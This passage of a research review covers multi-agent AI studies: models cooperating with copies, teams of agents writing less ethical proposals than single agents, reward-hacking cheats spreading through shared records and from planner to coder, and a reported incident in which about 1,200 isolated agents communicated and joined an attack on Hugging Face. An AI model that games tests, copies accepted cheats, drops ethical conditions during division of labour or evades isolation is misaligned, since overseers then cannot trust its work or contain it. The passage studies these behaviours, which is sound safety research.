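The first experiment fits this prediction. When both agents were prompted to maximise their own payoff, all four models contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more when told they were facing themselves, although they were facing a different model. However, when both agents were prompted to pursue collective welfare, the same information lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points, which reasoning from similarity does not explain.

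The effect on selfish agents also nearly disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning, leaving changes of between −0.6 and +0.5 points. In a third experiment, with four real copies, selfish Qwen3 agents gave more when told about the copies, selfish Llama 4 agents gave less, and the other two models showed no significant difference. Agents rarely mentioned playing themselves. These results show that the opponent's name can affect cooperation, but not that the agents expected a copy to match their choices.

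### Whether different models, personas or roles help

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether agents can avoid making the same choice. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some prompts promised a reward for giving the same answer as another participant, some promised one for giving a different answer, and the rest offered neither. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

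| | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive to match or differ | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The copies' choices shifted in the direction the incentives favoured, so by the first section's test they were partly strategic. But when rewarded for differing, the copies still matched far more often than people did. The rate varied widely by model, with copies of Gemma 3 27B matching 93% of the time and copies of DeepSeek-R1 11%. The data are from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

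The models could generate other valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 and pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy made little difference on average, although models without extended reasoning became better at giving answers that differed from their copy's.

Using different models helped most, cutting matches from 27% to 9% when agents were rewarded for differing. It also cut matches from 72% to 53% when agents were rewarded for matching, which would be a disadvantage in a team that needs a common file name or format. Personas based on the human participants' age, occupation and other traits made the copies' answers more like people's, but the copies still matched too often when rewarded for differing. Among pairs drawn from all the models, personas did not help agents differ.

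This experiment did not include working roles. A role will help if it settles the choice, for example by assigning an agent to odd rounds. But a planner and an executor on the same model might still pick the same branch name, because their roles don't determine how to name branches. To test this, ten copies could share the limited resource under three conditions: identical prompts, roles unrelated to the resource, and assigned turns.

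The main concern with a verifier is that it may miss the same faults as the executor. To test for this, researchers could give the same broken repairs to two verifiers of similar ability, only one of which runs on the executor's model. Even a verifier on a different model may miss some of the same faults. A 2025 paper by Kim and others, cited by Ballestero and colleagues, found that models' wrong answers are highly correlated.

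## How a team comes to break rules that single agents keep

Suppose the web shop forbids its agents to write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. An executor working alone might keep this rule every time, while a team built on the same model breaks it. The planner may leave the rule out of the executor's brief, and the verifier may assume that the planner has dealt with it. Or the executor may find in the log of past repairs that the shop accepted one that recognised the tests, and use the same trick.

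A team can break a rule through division of labour, because no role is responsible for keeping it, or through imitation, because an agent copies a violation it has seen. The first can happen even if no agent has seen a violation, and the second even if the agents have the same job. Neither requires an agreement or a reward, whereas the paired agents that approved each other's unverified work earned points by doing so.

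Several violations in one team do not establish either mechanism, because copies of one model can make the same bad choice independently, as in Anthropic's experiments. The useful comparisons are between a team and the same model working alone, and between agents that saw a violation and agents that did not.

### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied division of labour in two kinds of team. The first was a consultancy of managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who searched the web. The agents emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The team worked on ten client requests, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from lending and notes that its most profitable customers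 include poor and minority households that extend their loans and pay late fees.

In the software team, a project manager split the task into tickets, and coders did the work and approved each other's tickets. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, using data in which misinformation attracted more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

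A single agent running the same model also did each task. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers told it to simulate a discussion among the same roles, so that role-playing alone could not explain a difference. Language models graded the proposals for business value and for adherence to principles taken from Claude's constitution, the document that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the code and measured views, costs, misinformation and missed sepsis cases. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

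| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in every setting. In the paper's example, a single agent refused the bank's request, suggested financial education and fairer loans instead, and scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and designing products that keep customers borrowing for longer. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but the team responded only by adding a plan to document the bank's defence against regulators.

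### Refusals, human ratings and the business score

Refusals receive nearly full marks for ethics, and teams refused less often, so the difference in refusals could explain the gap on its own. When some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them, and the agent that wrote the proposal heard mainly from those still taking part.

On the original seven-point scale, single agents using Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the consultancies. Excluding all refusals lowers the difference to 2.27 points, so refusals explain about 22% of the original gap. Single agents averaged 6.86 when they refused and 5.75 when they complied. If the consultancies hardly ever refused, these averages imply that single agents refused in more than half of their runs.

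Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They told the raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ethics rating was 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents (0.70 without the refusals). Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters could not be measured. But the gap clearly does not come only from language-model graders scoring careful language higher.

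The higher business scores are less convincing. Proposals were graded on whether they solved the client's problem "rather than pivoting to a different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem", so a single agent that offered the bank a more ethical alternative lost business points. The grading therefore built part of the trade-off between ethics and business value into the scores. The software tasks do not have this problem, and the teams' business advantage on them was much smaller.

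### Whether dividing the work is the cause

Shen and colleagues read transcripts to explain the gap. Managers split up the task, and any condition they left out of a sub-task tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned financial projections or web searches did not. Objections often had no effect. In one software run, a coder proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second coder approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

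This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by restating the ethical condition in every sub-task or by letting an objecting agent block the proposal. In the paper's introduction, they mention experiments in which added review failed to close the gap, but they report no results from them. They also sampled 90 consultancies that differed in size, hierarchy, contacts and share of specialists, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of these. If narrow roles were the main cause, consultancies with a larger share of specialists should have done noticeably worse on ethics.

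The gap could also arise because teams search more widely for solutions. In the sepsis task, most single agents using Opus 4.1 wrote a simple prompt without examples, while teams tried more varied methods. A team that tries more methods is more likely to find a cheap policy, including one that misses more cases. The single agent may then score better on ethics only because it stopped looking earlier. To test this, one could let the single agent make many attempts, keep the one with the best business score, and see whether its ethics score falls as far as the team's.

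Some violations look like mistakes. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the team's documentation to minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The coder may have thought it was ranking articles for moderators to check, in which case no agent weighed honesty against views. Shen and colleagues say that neither agent could see the other's work, but coders shared a codebase, so either could have looked.

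The gap varies by model and task. With Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 Mini teams often failed to format their emails correctly. All of these models date from 2025, and the experiment would need repeating to show whether current ones behave the same way.

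### One accepted cheat in a shared record

The clearest evidence of imitation comes from teams whose members all have the same job. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified. Because every correct program fails the faulty test, agents that passed it had almost always cheated.

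In the team conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, an automatic label marked code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if it had not. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 16,129 of these, so most of the results describe that model.

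Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to imitate. Vaid traced this cheating to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents also cheated more when they read this sentence (30 of 68), and team agents with an empty record rarely cheated without it (4 of 68).

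In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures exaggerate the effect of seeing the cheat because agents were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat will tempt its teammates too, so the agents that saw a cheat were often working on more tempting problems. Vaid avoided this bias by planting the records. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

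| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single planted cheat raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points for Luna, 77 for GPT-4.1 and 41 for Terra. These effects are large, though smaller than the 90-point difference between 94% and 4%. The other two OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one.

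### Permission or a working method

Agents that see an accepted cheat might copy it because they infer that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to pass the test. Vaid tried to separate these two explanations by changing how the record presented the same cheat. When the record labelled the cheat "accepted", 96% of Luna agents cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut this to 68%. Agents also often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying, although written reasoning can leave out the actual cause.

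Permission cannot fully explain the copying, because most agents still copied the cheat when the record labelled it rejected. In another experiment, 81 of 84 agents copied a labelled cheat, and 74 of 84 copied it without the labels. No correct program could pass, so the cheat in the record was the only working example agents had.

A working example of a cheat may have less effect when an honest solution is available. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), an agent combined code from four coders, one of which the researchers had trained in a way that led it to cheat. When an honest coder's code also passed the tests, the final program almost never contained the cheat. With some models, the cheat appeared far more often when it was the only code that passed.

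It is unclear whether Vaid's agents were behaving strategically, because the experiments gave them no payoffs. They reacted to information about what the system would accept, as an agent seeking acceptance would. Researchers could test this by having the system also accept honest reports of a faulty test. An agent seeking only acceptance could then get it without cheating, while an agent imitating its teammates would probably continue to cheat.

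Agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated more often on later work. When given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. Most of the agents in the first group had probably just cheated too, so they may have been repeating their own behaviour. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it had not.

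### Thresholds for joining in

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of how riots and other collective behaviour spread. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot, so two almost identical crowds can behave very differently.

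In these terms, 9% of Vaid's GPT-4.1 agents had a threshold of zero, 77% needed to see one accepted cheat, and 8% needed two or three. The remaining 6% needed more or would never have joined. Because one accepted cheat is enough for most members of such a team, the spread of cheating depends on whether anyone starts, not on a long chain of agents joining one after another. If each agent independently has a 9% chance of cheating first, at least one does so in 31% of teams of four and 78% of teams of 16.

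Those two percentages are rough, because copies of a model working on the same problem do not choose independently. Granovetter's model also gives each person a fixed threshold, while a language model may respond differently each time it sees the same record. A more natural approach for agents is to treat each exposure as changing the probability that an agent cheats.

Hu and colleagues do this for a chain of agents in which each sees k programs that passed the tests in the previous step. Let x be the share of those programs that cheat, θ₁ the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among its k examples, and u₀ its probability of passing the tests when it has seen none. When cheats are rare, an agent sees one with a probability of about kx, so it produces a cheat with a probability of about kxθ₁. It passes the tests with a probability of about u₀. The share of passing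 programs that cheat in the next step is therefore about Rx, where

R = kθ₁/u₀

The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, if k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is 1.25 for an agent that passes 40% of the time without cheating and about 0.63 for one that passes 80% of the time. Cheating spreads more easily on harder tasks because agents write fewer honest programs, so cheats make up a larger share of the total. If every agent had to see two cheats before joining in, θ₁ would be zero and a rare cheat would die out.

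In Hu's experiments, cheating persisted or grew in several chains of hard tasks after the original cheater had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one type of cheat became more common along the chain, and agents justified it more often and more persuasively in code comments.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also tested whether a cheat could spread when agents saw only part of a larger group. Each network had 256 agents: one planted agent that cheated in every round, 64 planted agents that submitted honest code, and 191 live agents. Each live agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

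Imitation cannot explain most of the initial 11%. That is about 21 agents per network, but only six positions were next to the planted cheater, so at least 15 of those agents cheated without having seen a cheat. In Vaid's separate experiment with failing teammates, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none that saw an empty record. Evidently, seeing honest failures can also push an agent to cheat, which could explain the cheating that imitation does not.

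Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This suggests that imitation contributed to the later rise, although Vaid chose only where to place the planted cheater and did not randomly assign agents to the two groups. On the second problem, which made up a third of the experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule even though their networks also contained a planted cheater, so whether a cheat spreads can depend heavily on the problem.

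### Reviewers and warnings

Replacing the automatic label with a reviewer that reads the code helps less than one might expect. Vaid's reviewer, another Luna agent, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers that saw these cheats (34%) went on to cheat. The experiment had no control group of workers that saw no cheat, so it is hard to say how many of the 59 were imitating. The baseline could be the 7% of Luna agents that cheated when working alone or the 44% that cheated after reading how acceptance worked. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

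Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, the number of agents that copied an unlabelled cheat fell from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, one warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 61 to 12 of 80, and a second warning cut it to 2. But if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. A note in the record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

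Vaid therefore recommends that a system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In the web shop, this would mean keeping some discount codes out of the executor's tests and trying them before adding the repair to the log.

### Cheating that passes from planner to coder

Vaid's agents all had the same role, but Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating passes from one role to another. They trained small open models with a flawed scoring system, and the models learned to fool it, for example by adding a file that made failed tests appear to pass. A trained model then either supplied five programs as examples for another coder or acted as the planner and told the coder what to do. A program counted as a cheat if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. The table gives the percentage of coders' first attempts that counted as cheats.

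| Coder | After seeing example code | After receiving a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 13.3% |

With an honest planner, none of these models cheated on the first attempt. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the trained model may have included the trick in its programs more often than in its plans, but the difference between models is still informative. Llama never copied the cheat from code but carried it out when a planner proposed it, while Opus 4.7 did the opposite. Llama may have needed a description in words, or it may have treated the plan as an instruction its role required it to follow. Presenting the same text as a suggestion from another coder would help distinguish these explanations.

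A low cheating rate on the first attempt can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1% of its first attempts after seeing this model's code. When it failed and received the error report, it then cheated in 14.5% of those cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. Opus 4.7 copied far more readily than GPT-5.5 in this study, but in Vaid's experiments the OpenAI models copied and Opus 5.5 did not. The experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not show that one developer's models are generally more resistant.

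Separate verifiers stopped most of the cheats before delivery but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they knew the program had passed the tests. An acceptance label can therefore mislead the agent that checks the work as well as the agents that copy it.

### Where the first violation comes from

Most of this evidence on imitation comes from experiments in which the researchers supplied the first violation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and Hu and colleagues trained their first cheaters. The results show how a violation spreads, but not how often one would arise in a working team. Vaid's live teams did start cheating on their own, but they did so in response to a sentence about acceptance and on problems they could not pass honestly.

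Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and others (2026) of autonomous research swarms, in which some agents reported a cheat to the rest but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Vaid suggests the reports failed because warnings lose most of their effect once the system has accepted a cheat. The warning experiments support this explanation, but they used a different task, so they cannot establish what happened in the case study.

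METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real incident in July 2026 that involved many more agents. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI were supposed to be isolated but found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. They were not a team with fixed roles, although one agent began coordinating the work and handing out tasks. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake, much like Vaid's programmers. METR found that agents shared methods and recruited one another, but there was no comparable group that could not communicate, so nobody can say how many would have broken the rules alone.
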